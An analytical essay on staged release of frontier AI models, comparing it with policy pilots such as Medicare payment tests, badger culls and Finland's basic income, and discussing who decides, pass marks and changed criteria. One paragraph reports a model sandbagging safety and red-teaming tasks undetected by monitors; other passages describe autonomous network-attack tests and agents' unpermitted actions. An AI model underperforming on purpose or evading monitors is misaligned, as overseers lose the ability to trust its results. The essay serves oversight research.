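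The Tennessee researchers' result about smaller classes broadly held up, but hiring extra teachers across a whole state leaves some schools short of staff in a way that hiring for a few schools doesn't. A trial across an entire region might have revealed the problem, and so would comparing 20,000 with 5,000.

California also made the effects harder to measure. It had no statewide tests until the 1997–98 school year, so nobody could compare pupils' scores with those from before the reform. Nearly every school then adopted smaller classes in the first two grades, which left researchers few schools for comparison.

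### Standing in for people who are not there

Some differences between early and later customers are easy to correct for. Suppose 80% of the tasks in the limited stage come from organisations with experienced technical staff, where the new model takes 10 unpermitted actions per 10,000 tasks. The other 20% come from less experienced organisations, where the rate is 35. The overall rate is 15. If the proportions reverse after general release, it will rise to 30, although the model hasn't changed. If the current model's rate is 40 for both kinds of customer, the new model's rate would be less than half of that with the first mix but three-quarters of it with the second. The developer should therefore recalculate its result for the mix of customers it expects.

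This method can't correct for attackers whom vetting excludes entirely, and some programmes choose participants who are nearly the opposite of attackers. Anthropic, for instance, picked the newer members of Project Glasswing because an attack on their software could be catastrophic.

The expected harm from misuse is roughly

$$H = N \times q \times h,$$

where *N* is the number of serious attempts, *q* the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards and *h* the average harm when one does. Red teams can help to estimate *q*, and tests of dangerous capabilities give some idea of *h*. Neither gives much information about *N*, which depends on how many people want to do harm, how useful they think the model would be and what else they could use.

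Before releasing Astra, OpenAI attacked it in new ways and also repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer worked. These repeat tests are valuable, but they cover only attacks that somebody has already found. Hired testers have a contract and a deadline, while criminals can spend months on one target, share what works and use stolen accounts. The two groups may also have different goals, so a tester looking for a spectacular exploit may overlook a dull way to make thousands of fraudulent emails more convincing.

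Automated red-teaming has a further weakness if the attacker is a frontier model, because the model may hold back. In November 2026, two months after Astra's general release, OpenAI reported that the model had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming. Kovacs (2026) writes in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. A developer that relied on such a model to attack its safeguards might overestimate how strong they were.

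The developer could also admit a random sample of ordinary users before everyone else. This gives a much better picture of honest customers, but a small sample may contain no attackers. If one user in 100,000 is a serious attacker, a sample of 20,000 has only about an 18% chance of including at least one. A sample of a million would include about ten, but a stage that large is close to a general release.

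### When everyone has the model

California's calculation also applies to AI. Suppose the 200 organisations produce 400 safety alerts a day, and ten reviewers check 40 each. With 20,000 similar organisations, there would be 40,000 alerts a day, and the developer would need 1,000 reviewers. If it can train 100 a month, that would take about ten months. It could widen access more slowly, let software close most of the alerts, or have beginners review them. Each choice has a drawback that the limited stage would not have shown.

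The shortage may also be outside the company. Maintainers, for example, could not patch flaws as fast as Project Glasswing found them. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need models this good at finding flaws. Wider access would not necessarily make the backlog worse, because these users might also write patches with the models, but a programme with 200 members can't show whether wider access would increase patching more than it increased the discovery of flaws.

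Other effects depend on how often copies of the model deal with one another. If companies trade with each other at random and 1% of them use the model to negotiate, it will be on both sides of one deal in 10,000. If half of them use it, that rises to one deal in four. Two copies might share a mistaken belief about a contract and both fail to notice it. Thousands of copies might react to the same news by cancelling orders from the same supplier, which could bankrupt a firm that would have survived losing one customer.

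In a limited stage with 200 organisations spread across many industries, these encounters would be rare. The developer could learn more by giving access to most of the firms in one small industry. It could also run thousands of copies of the system together in a simulated market, which is cheaper and safer, but the results would depend on the developer's guesses about how firms would behave.

### Skills that fade slowly

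A bookkeeper who lets the model check every invoice may be just as good at spotting a false one after eight weeks but noticeably worse after a year. Her employer may still not see the decline, because the model is catching the errors. Her lost skill matters when the model is unavailable or makes a mistake that she would once have caught.

To measure this, the developer could ask some users to do a sample of their work without the model before they get access, and again after eight weeks, six months and a year. It would also need a control group, since people's skills change for other reasons. In Moving to Opportunity, researchers could compare families with a control group for well over a decade. A developer loses most of its control group on the day of general release, unless it pays some organisations to go without the model.

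The first 200 organisations can give some warning of slow effects because they will have used the model longest. But if general release follows immediately, their head start is only eight weeks. By the time the developer discovers a problem that takes six months to appear, everyone who joined at general release will have been using the model for about four months.

A team can depend on the model even if it has kept its skills, because it may no longer have enough people to do the work by hand. The developer can ask the team to work for a day without the model and record how much work the team finishes. That would also show how easily the developer could withdraw the model later.

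### Evidence that arrived three months later

On 1 December 2026, three months after GPT-6 Astra's general release, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported how well that model and its successor could attack a simulated company network without human help. The institute had built this network, Zero Energy, with better defences than its earlier networks and had not planted a way in.

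The models began on a computer with network access but no login details, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator in the company's research division. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and a technical fault cut short a twelfth. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, which is still high. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

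The improvement had been fast. In April, the AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The test differed from a real attack through the public version of Astra in several ways:

| Test condition | Probable effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Easier than with the public version |
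| No people or AI systems responded to the attack | Easier |
| A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services | Easier |
| The systems lacked recent patches, and some Windows protections were off | Easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear: less to search, but fewer ways in |
| The models had no internet access | Harder |
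| No person guided the models | Harder |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute also regarded the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or better supporting software might improve them. The results are strong evidence of what the models can do when nothing restrains them, but they don't measure how often an attacker could get the public version to do the same.

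The institute's results supported the Critical rating that OpenAI had given Astra before its release. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another outside tester, Irregular, had also reported a large increase, with the model solving 86 of 226 hacking challenges against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The December results therefore don't show that the release was a mistake. But they could have differed from the company's own assessment, and hundreds of millions of people might already have been using the model.

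Late evidence of this kind is hard to avoid. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a developer would rarely hold a model back until every useful test existed. A test that comes too late for one model can still be ready for the next. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

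### Criteria for continuing

If important evidence will arrive after general release, the developer needs a criterion for keeping access wide as well as one for widening it. The criterion for keeping it wide can have the same six parts. For example, the developer might decide that on the last day of the third month, access stays wide only if the rate of unpermitted actions among all customers is still no more than half the old model's, judged by the same standard of evidence. To make that comparison, the developer has to keep the old model running for a random sample of customers.

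For misuse, the developer can check its assumptions about the terms in the formula for *H*. After release, it can start to estimate *N* by counting the accounts that make serious attempts, though it will miss those its monitors don't detect. If a new outside test shows that a successful attack could do four times as much damage as the developer had assumed, the safeguards must let through only a quarter as many attempts to keep expected harm the same. The developer should therefore reconsider its pass mark for safeguards whenever its estimate of a model's abilities rises sharply.

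OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes monitoring the released model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, which takes significant computing power. But the overview gives no alert rate at which OpenAI would restrict access again.

Widening in smaller steps would make many of these checks more useful. The developer could go from 200 customers to two million in four steps, increasing the number tenfold each time. Before each step, it could predict the number of alerts, the waiting time for support and the rate of unpermitted actions. If alerts per customer stay the same from 200 to 2,000 customers but double at 20,000, the developer would learn that scale matters before reaching two million. Two weeks at each step would add about two months, a substantial delay, and would still be too short for slow effects to appear.

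A step can also widen access to only some capabilities. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, described how OpenAI did this with Astra, letting ordinary customers use the model while keeping the riskiest part of the release small.

All of this assumes that the developer can reverse a deployment step. It can switch off access to a hosted model in minutes, but it can't recover a file that an attacker has stolen or rehire staff whom a customer has dismissed. Popularity can also make a step hard to reverse. By 1999 California's smaller classes were enormously popular, according to Education Week (1999), even though they had worsened the shortage of teachers. The developer should keep the old model available and try switching a few willing customers back to it in the first month, before they have reorganised their work around the new one.

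## Who decides, and what follows from each result

On the last day of week eight, the developer with 200 organisations might learn that its new model has missed the pass mark by one unpermitted action. What happens next depends on the decision rule. Under an *automatic rule*, access stays limited and nobody can overrule the result. Social impact bonds work this way, because the contract fixes what the government pays for each result. Under a *rule with a recorded override*, access stays limited unless a named person signs a written explanation for widening it. An *advisory finding* goes to executives, who decide how much weight to give it.

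An automatic rule resists pressure best, but nobody can set it aside if the detector miscounted. Executives can ignore an advisory finding with few consequences for themselves. Allowing recorded overrides is a reasonable compromise if people rarely use them, and a rough calculation suggests that few overrides would be justified.

Suppose again that the model has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and that the limited stage reveals a fault three times in four but also raises a false alarm for one sound model in ten. Out of 100 such stages, 23 would end in failure, 15 with a faulty model and 8 with a sound one. After a failure, the chance that the model is sound is 8/23, or about 35%. The safety board should override the result only if that chance rises above 75%, the threshold set earlier from the developer's own gains and losses. Reaching 75% would take evidence about 5.6 times as likely to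 appear with a sound model as with a faulty one. A repair followed by a clean retest might be that strong. The engineers' confidence probably isn't, since they would often feel confident about a faulty model too.

It also matters who sets the test, who measures the result and who decides what to do about it. If the product team does all three, a written override will record the team's reasons but won't make the team any less keen to release.

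### The expansion test in Medicare

In 2010 the US Congress wrote a success criterion into the Affordable Care Act. The act set up the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation to test new ways of paying doctors and hospitals, known as payment models. The health secretary may expand a payment model nationally only if the secretary expects this to cut spending without reducing the quality of care, or to improve quality without raising spending. The chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare must also certify that expansion would not increase net spending. The agency can dismiss the chief actuary only for cause, so its leaders can't easily punish the actuary for an unwelcome answer.

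By law, the secretary can't expand a payment model that fails this test, but can decide whether to expand one that passes. This rule suits situations where the people running a trial usually want to expand it.

By 2021 the centre had launched more than 50 payment models. Six had produced statistically significant savings, and four had met the test for expansion. The first of the four let groups of doctors and hospitals keep part of any savings they made on their patients' care, and it had saved about $384 million in two years. The others were a diabetes prevention programme, a requirement for prior approval of routine ambulance journeys, and a scheme that paid home health agencies in nine states according to the quality of their care. Some of the remaining models were still running, but the small number that had passed shows that expansion was not automatic.

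In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes independent forecasts for Congress, estimated that the centre had increased federal spending by $5.4 billion between 2011 and 2020, or about 0.1% of Medicare's net spending. The office had originally expected savings. Running the payment models had cost $7.9 billion, while they had reduced spending on care by only $2.6 billion (figures are rounded). This result is disappointing for the centre, but it is weaker evidence against the expansion test, because Congress had not required the trials themselves to recover their costs, and expanding the unsuccessful ones would probably have cost more.

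Critics consider the test too narrow. The chief actuary counts government spending, so a payment model that prevented 1,000 deaths a year at a net cost of $1 million could not expand under this power. The test can also miss savings when doctors in a trial change how they treat all their patients and neighbouring practices copy them, because the comparison group then improves too and the measured effect shrinks. The centre argued in 2021 that it should judge its success partly by lasting change across the health system. Such change matters, but it would be much easier to claim than a certified saving.

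The centre can also follow an unsuccessful trial with a similar one. It paid family doctors extra fees to coordinate care in a programme that began in 2012, then in a revised version from 2017 and another from 2021. Neither of the first two saved enough to cover its fees. Each new version may have contained improvements, but an AI developer could use the same method to keep a failing model in staged deployment by adding one revised stage after another. A decision rule should therefore limit the number of stages as well as control what happens after each.

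### The badger culls of 2013

England's badger cull pilots had both published standards and an independent panel, but the panel could only advise. Badgers can pass tuberculosis to cattle, and in 2013 the government licensed farmers' companies to kill badgers in parts of Somerset and Gloucestershire. The pilots tested whether marksmen could shoot free-roaming badgers effectively, humanely and safely. They did not test whether culling would reduce disease in cattle, which an earlier randomised trial had examined.

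To meet the standard for effectiveness, the companies had to remove at least 70% of the badgers in each area within six weeks. This figure was based on the earlier trial, which had suggested that killing too few badgers could make matters worse, because the survivors roam further and spread the disease. The standard for humaneness was that no more than 5% of the badgers should take longer than five minutes to die.

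The panel reported in April 2014 that the culls had met the standard for safety but neither of the others. Scientists had estimated the share of badgers removed by identifying individuals from DNA in hair collected before the cull, then checking how many of them were among the dead. The companies had killed fewer than half the badgers in each area, even with cage traps. Between 7.4% and 22.8% of the badgers shot at were probably still alive after five minutes.

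The environment secretary, Owen Paterson, continued the culls in both areas, changed how the marksmen worked, and postponed plans to extend the culls to new areas that year. The government argued that bovine tuberculosis was a serious problem that had cost taxpayers £500 million in ten years, that pilots exist to teach lessons, and that culling brings benefits only if it continues for several years. The last argument has some force, because stopping after one poor year might have left farmers worse off than never starting. But the government knew this beforehand, and could have decided then what it would do if a cull removed only 40% of the badgers.

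The independent panel did not continue into the second year. The Badger Trust, a charity, challenged this in court and lost. The government began culling in a third area in 2015 and in seven more in 2016. By 2023 the culls had killed more than 200,000 badgers. In 2015 the British Veterinary Association, which had supported the pilots, withdrew its support for shooting free-roaming badgers.

Failure did have some consequences, including better training and a delay of at least a year for other areas. The public also knew exactly which standards the culls had missed, which it does not know about most AI releases. But publishing the standards did not commit the minister to following them, because no rule connected the panel's findings to the decision about the next cull.

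### The executive order of June 2026

The US government now has a role in releasing some AI models, although the consequences of its tests are much less clear than in Medicare. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. According to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

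The order makes all of this voluntary and states that it should not be read as a licensing requirement. It therefore limits how long the review can last but does not specify what the government must find for a release to go ahead. Nor does it specify what happens if the government finds something alarming on day 29. The NSA's threshold is a capability threshold that determines which models the government will review.

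Companies may find it hard to refuse to take part, even though participation is voluntary. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden point out that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do so might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. The administration also has stronger tools. Ten days after signing the order, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) quotes the Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji, who thinks companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk.

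Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for the criteria it used to assess models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

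The government has a good reason to keep the questions in a detailed hacking test secret, since they could reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about, but it could still publish the pass mark. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not currently know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that in the European Union, by contrast, officials can demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate it under powers set out in a published law.

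The government can fix a pass mark in advance even if it keeps the mark secret. It could deposit the mark with a congressional committee before testing starts. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the document that sets the mark, which is a short code computed from the text that anyone can later use to check that the text has not changed. The document would need to include some random text, or outsiders could compute the codes for every likely pass mark and find the one that matched. Either method would stop officials from changing the mark after seeing the results.

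Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework also exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd if the aim is to catch mistakes before release, since developers can't recall these models. One defence is that the best open models lag behind the best closed ones, so reviewers will usually encounter a dangerous ability in a closed model first.

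### Twenty approved customers

The government had already intervened in a release before the framework was ready. In late June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. A source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*) that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 approved customers.

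OpenAI judged that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, but cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI expected to widen access "in the coming weeks" and did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default. Neither OpenAI nor the government had published a test that would end the restriction.

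It was also unclear who could end it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Requiring every office's approval gives each one a veto. If five offices must agree, and each independently has a 90% chance of approving a sound model in time, the chance that all five do is only about 59%. According to Gao, the White House still had not put any single department or official in charge as of August.

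Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress and co-author of a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got access: "No law. No process. No oversight." The administration could reply that it had to act before finishing its framework because a model with new hacking skills was about to launch. That may justify a short restriction, but it doesn't explain why officials could not write down the conditions for lifting the restriction on the day they imposed it.

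### Deciders inside the companies

Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision on a release and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision. A safety finding can therefore stop a release only if someone responsible for the whole business, including its revenue, agrees.

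Anthropic also has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. Anthropic's log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) records a modest increase in the trust's powers. Since 29 April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers requires the trust's approval. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

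The power to approve reviewers makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly one. But the log contains no mention of a power to block a release. If the trust opposed a release, its main remedy would be to replace directors, who could then overrule or replace the chief executive. That might work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it is far too slow and drastic for a disagreement on the last day of week eight.

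Both companies could fix this without giving up control. They could require a safety officer whose pay does not depend on the launch to co-sign any release that misses its pass mark. Anthropic's trust could have the right to see every such override before release, and 48 hours to object in writing.

Anthropic's recent delays show what internal discretion can achieve, though accounts differ on what the company delayed by six weeks. Johnson reported that it was the release of a finished model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described a delay in training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Johnson quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, describing a separate pause in general releases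 until the company's misuse classifiers improve. If so, the pause on releases had no set length. On either account, Anthropic itself set the standard, measured the classifiers and will decide when they are good enough.

### Assessors with desks at OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would study whether models might secretly work against their developers, and METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire would examine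 the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their safeguards, whether tests can provoke them into doing so, whether they have done so during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

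These rules help readers, who can trust a conclusion less if they learn that OpenAI removed the evidence for it. The restrictions on access are more damaging, because employees often know about problems that nobody has put into a report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

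EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access could prevent a definite finding. OpenAI should decide now how it will treat an inconclusive report. If it carries on as though Apollo had found nothing wrong, it will benefit from having restricted Apollo's access.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since the announced terms deal with access and publication, and the first assessments concern training and internal use more than release. The published details do not fix what effect an assessor's finding would have on a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had itself warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings had little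 influence on decisions.

A wider agreement has the same gap. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. But the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against.

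The division of labour in these cases varies a good deal:

| Case | Who set the test | Who measured | Who decided | What failure led to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare payment models | Congress | Evaluators hired by the agency, then the chief actuary | The health secretary | No national expansion |
| Badger culls | The government and its advisers | An independent panel | The environment secretary | New methods and a delay elsewhere |
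| GPT-5.6 preview | No published test | OpenAI and government agencies | Government officials | Unknown |
| OpenAI's releases | OpenAI | OpenAI and invited testers | The chief executive or a delegate | Whatever the decider chose |
| Apollo's assessment | Apollo and OpenAI | Apollo | OpenAI | No announced consequence |

### Proposals for a legal gate

Several AI companies have proposed that Congress write rules for frontier models. In June 2026, Amodei argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). A framework Anthropic published the same day would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if their developers earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research (Quartz, 2026). Those companies would need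 independent safety tests, and the government could delay or block a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November sequel to an essay on slowing AI development, proposes five measures: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Amodei also suggested that Congress could let a federal testing centre decide when a company should pause.

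Other companies want something looser. According to Gao, Google proposes an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, to check voluntary safety audits. OpenAI has pressed for a single national standard to replace differing state laws. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's plan for giving much more detail on replacing state laws than on the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the scheme would depend on.

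That criticism identifies the hardest part of any legal gate. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential draft bill from Anthropic would allow the government to block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures define how severe the harm must be, but a workable test must also define how likely it must be, because almost any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster on that scale. If the law left the probability open, regulators could block nearly every model or almost none, depending on how cautious they were.

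The Medicare test offers a partial answer. Congress could state the outcome and who has the burden of proof, and leave the technical judgment to an official with some protection from dismissal. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the federal testing centre, supposedly an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to the White House. If officials there decided which companies could release their models and had no such protection, a president could use their decisions to reward friends and punish critics.

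An AI gate would also have to work much faster than Medicare's, where trials often last five years, so the law would need to specify what happens if the testers run out of time. If a release goes ahead automatically on day 60, Congress could make the gate meaningless by underfunding the testers. If the release waits for an answer, the agency could block a model without ever giving a reason. One solution is to hold the release by default but allow the company to ask a court for a decision within, say, two weeks.

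The most common political objection is that such rules would entrench the companies that already lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself when Amodei's own company was ahead. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that early limits on models would leave the market to a few large companies with closed models, although all three have a commercial interest in open models.

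The objection has some basis. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but only 0.05% of the revenue of one earning $40 billion. Established companies also have more staff to negotiate the details of a test, and might steer it towards things their own models already do well.

Anthropic's size thresholds would protect most new companies, however, and a waiting period that applied only to the strongest models would slow the leading companies first. The present arrangements favour incumbents too. RUSI's article argues that without shared standards each company has to negotiate separately with the government, and that early access can itself become a commercial advantage. A start-up with no contacts in Washington would probably find it easier to meet a published test than to get onto a list of 20 approved customers.

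Congress could reduce the remaining advantage by funding the tests with a fee proportional to AI revenue and having people with no stake in any developer write them. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, could push an AI bill through, though the White House might resist it.

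## Changing the criteria after the start

In week three, the developer with 200 organisations notices that its detector counts temporary files as unpermitted actions. Both models create these files and then delete them, and no customer has complained, so the safety board wants to leave them out. With the files included, the current model has taken 300 unpermitted actions and the new one 165 in the same number of tasks, a ratio of 0.55. Leaving them out lowers the counts to 250 and 95 and the ratio to 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48), which changes the result from a fail to a pass.

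It may still be right. An *amendment* is a recorded change to a success criterion after the developer has fixed it, and some amendments correct real mistakes. People call a change "moving the goalposts" when they think its purpose is to let a failing result pass. Outsiders can't see purposes, but they can ask five questions:

1. Did the change come before anyone knew the results?
2. Is it dated and public?
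3. Did the people who made it give a reason?
4. Who approved it?
5. Does the developer still report results against the old criterion?

Reporting the result against the old criterion as well helps most, because a reader who sees both 0.55 and 0.38 can judge what difference the temporary files make. A stated reason is weak evidence on its own, since people can nearly always find one. Approval is stronger evidence if the approver gains nothing from the release.

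Timing is harder to judge for an AI developer than for a medical researcher, because the developer checks its logs every day. The main concern is whether the people proposing the change knew how it would affect the result. Here the board could have asked an engineer who had not seen the counts to decide whether temporary files were harmless.

### A new benefit rule in Finland

Someone outside a trial can undermine its success criterion without changing the wording. From January 2017 to December 2018, Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, paid 2,000 unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month. Kela chose them at random from people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving basic unemployment benefits. They had to take part, and they kept the money if they found work. About 173,000 people in the same position formed the control group. The government mainly wanted to know whether a basic income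 would get more people into work.

Halfway through the experiment, in January 2018, a new law cut unemployment benefit by 4.65% for claimants who did too little work or training over about three months. The law applied to both groups, but it affected a larger share of the control group because some people on the basic income no longer claimed unemployment benefit. From then on, the experiment compared a basic income with a stricter benefit system than planned.

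In 2017, before the new rule, people on the basic income worked 49.6 days on average and the control group worked 49.3. From November 2017 to October 2018, people on the basic income worked 78 days, about six more than the control group. The researchers could not tell how much of that gap came from the basic income. The true effect was larger than six days if the new rule pushed people in the control group into jobs, and smaller if it mostly pushed them into courses that kept them from working.

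The well-being results looked better. In a telephone survey near the end, basic income recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the control group. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group responded, and nobody had surveyed either group before the payments began. Contented recipients may have been more willing to answer questions about the scheme.

When Kela published the first results in February 2019, many headlines reported that the basic income had made people happier but had not got them into work. Supporters of a basic income emphasized the gain in happiness, while opponents emphasized the failure to get people into work. The government had already declined to extend the experiment. Anyone who called the experiment a success because of the survey's findings on happiness was replacing its main outcome, employment, with another after seeing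 the results. The researchers themselves continued to report employment.

The benefit rule does well on the five questions. Parliament passed it openly, for its own reasons, before anyone had results. The questions help detect a biased change, but a change made in good faith can do just as much damage to a comparison. Kela's result for 2017 remains the cleanest evidence on jobs because it covers only the period before the new rule. The developer's comparison would be damaged in the same way if another team updated the current public model in week four. The developer could avoid this by keeping an unchanged copy of that model for the comparison, or could at least report the weeks before and after the update separately.

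### Australia's cashless debit card

In early 2016 the Australian government began a trial of a cashless debit card in two regions, Ceduna in South Australia and the East Kimberley in Western Australia. It put 80% of most working-age welfare payments onto the card, which people could not use to buy alcohol, gamble or withdraw cash. The trial was planned to last 12 months and aimed to reduce harm from alcohol, drugs and gambling.

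In March 2017 the government released encouraging interim findings and announced that the trial would continue. In the final evaluation, published later that year, 41% of participants who drank reported drinking less often than before the card. But the evaluators had not surveyed the same people before the trial, so they relied on participants' memories. People also may not answer candidly when researchers working for the government that controls their benefits ask about drinking. Of all participants, 32% said the card had made their lives worse and 23% said it had made them better.

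The Australian National Audit Office examined the trial in July 2018 and found that the Department of Social Services had monitored and evaluated the card inadequately. The baseline data had weaknesses, and the department had not used all the available administrative records. The auditors wrote that these problems made it difficult to conclude whether social harm had fallen. The government had already extended the card to a third region by then, and it added a fourth in January 2019.

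A second audit, in June 2022, found that the department ran the card fairly well but had still not shown that the card met its objectives. The department had few performance measures and no targets for them. Parliament had extended the scheme several times, most recently to the end of 2022. A newly elected government then abolished the card.

Ministers extended the trial publicly and gave reasons, but they did so after seeing favourable interim results. It is hard to say whether the extensions changed the criteria for success, because the trial never had a defined result it needed to reach. Supporters and opponents could both argue that the evidence supported them, and nobody could show that the card had failed a test the government had set for it. Four years after the first audit, the end date had moved repeatedly and there were still no targets.

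### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers capability thresholds rather than the release of one model, but it is an unusually good case for the five questions because the company keeps old versions online and logs its changes. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

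Anthropic revised the details several times before it changed that commitment. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required an argument, backed by evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are fair points about a policy meant to last for years, but the change also gave the company more freedom to choose its evidence.

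The same update lengthened the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed that it had recently missed the old deadline by three days, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Loosening a deadline shortly after missing it looks bad, but Anthropic's account of how it had fallen short of the old rules let readers judge the new ones for themselves.

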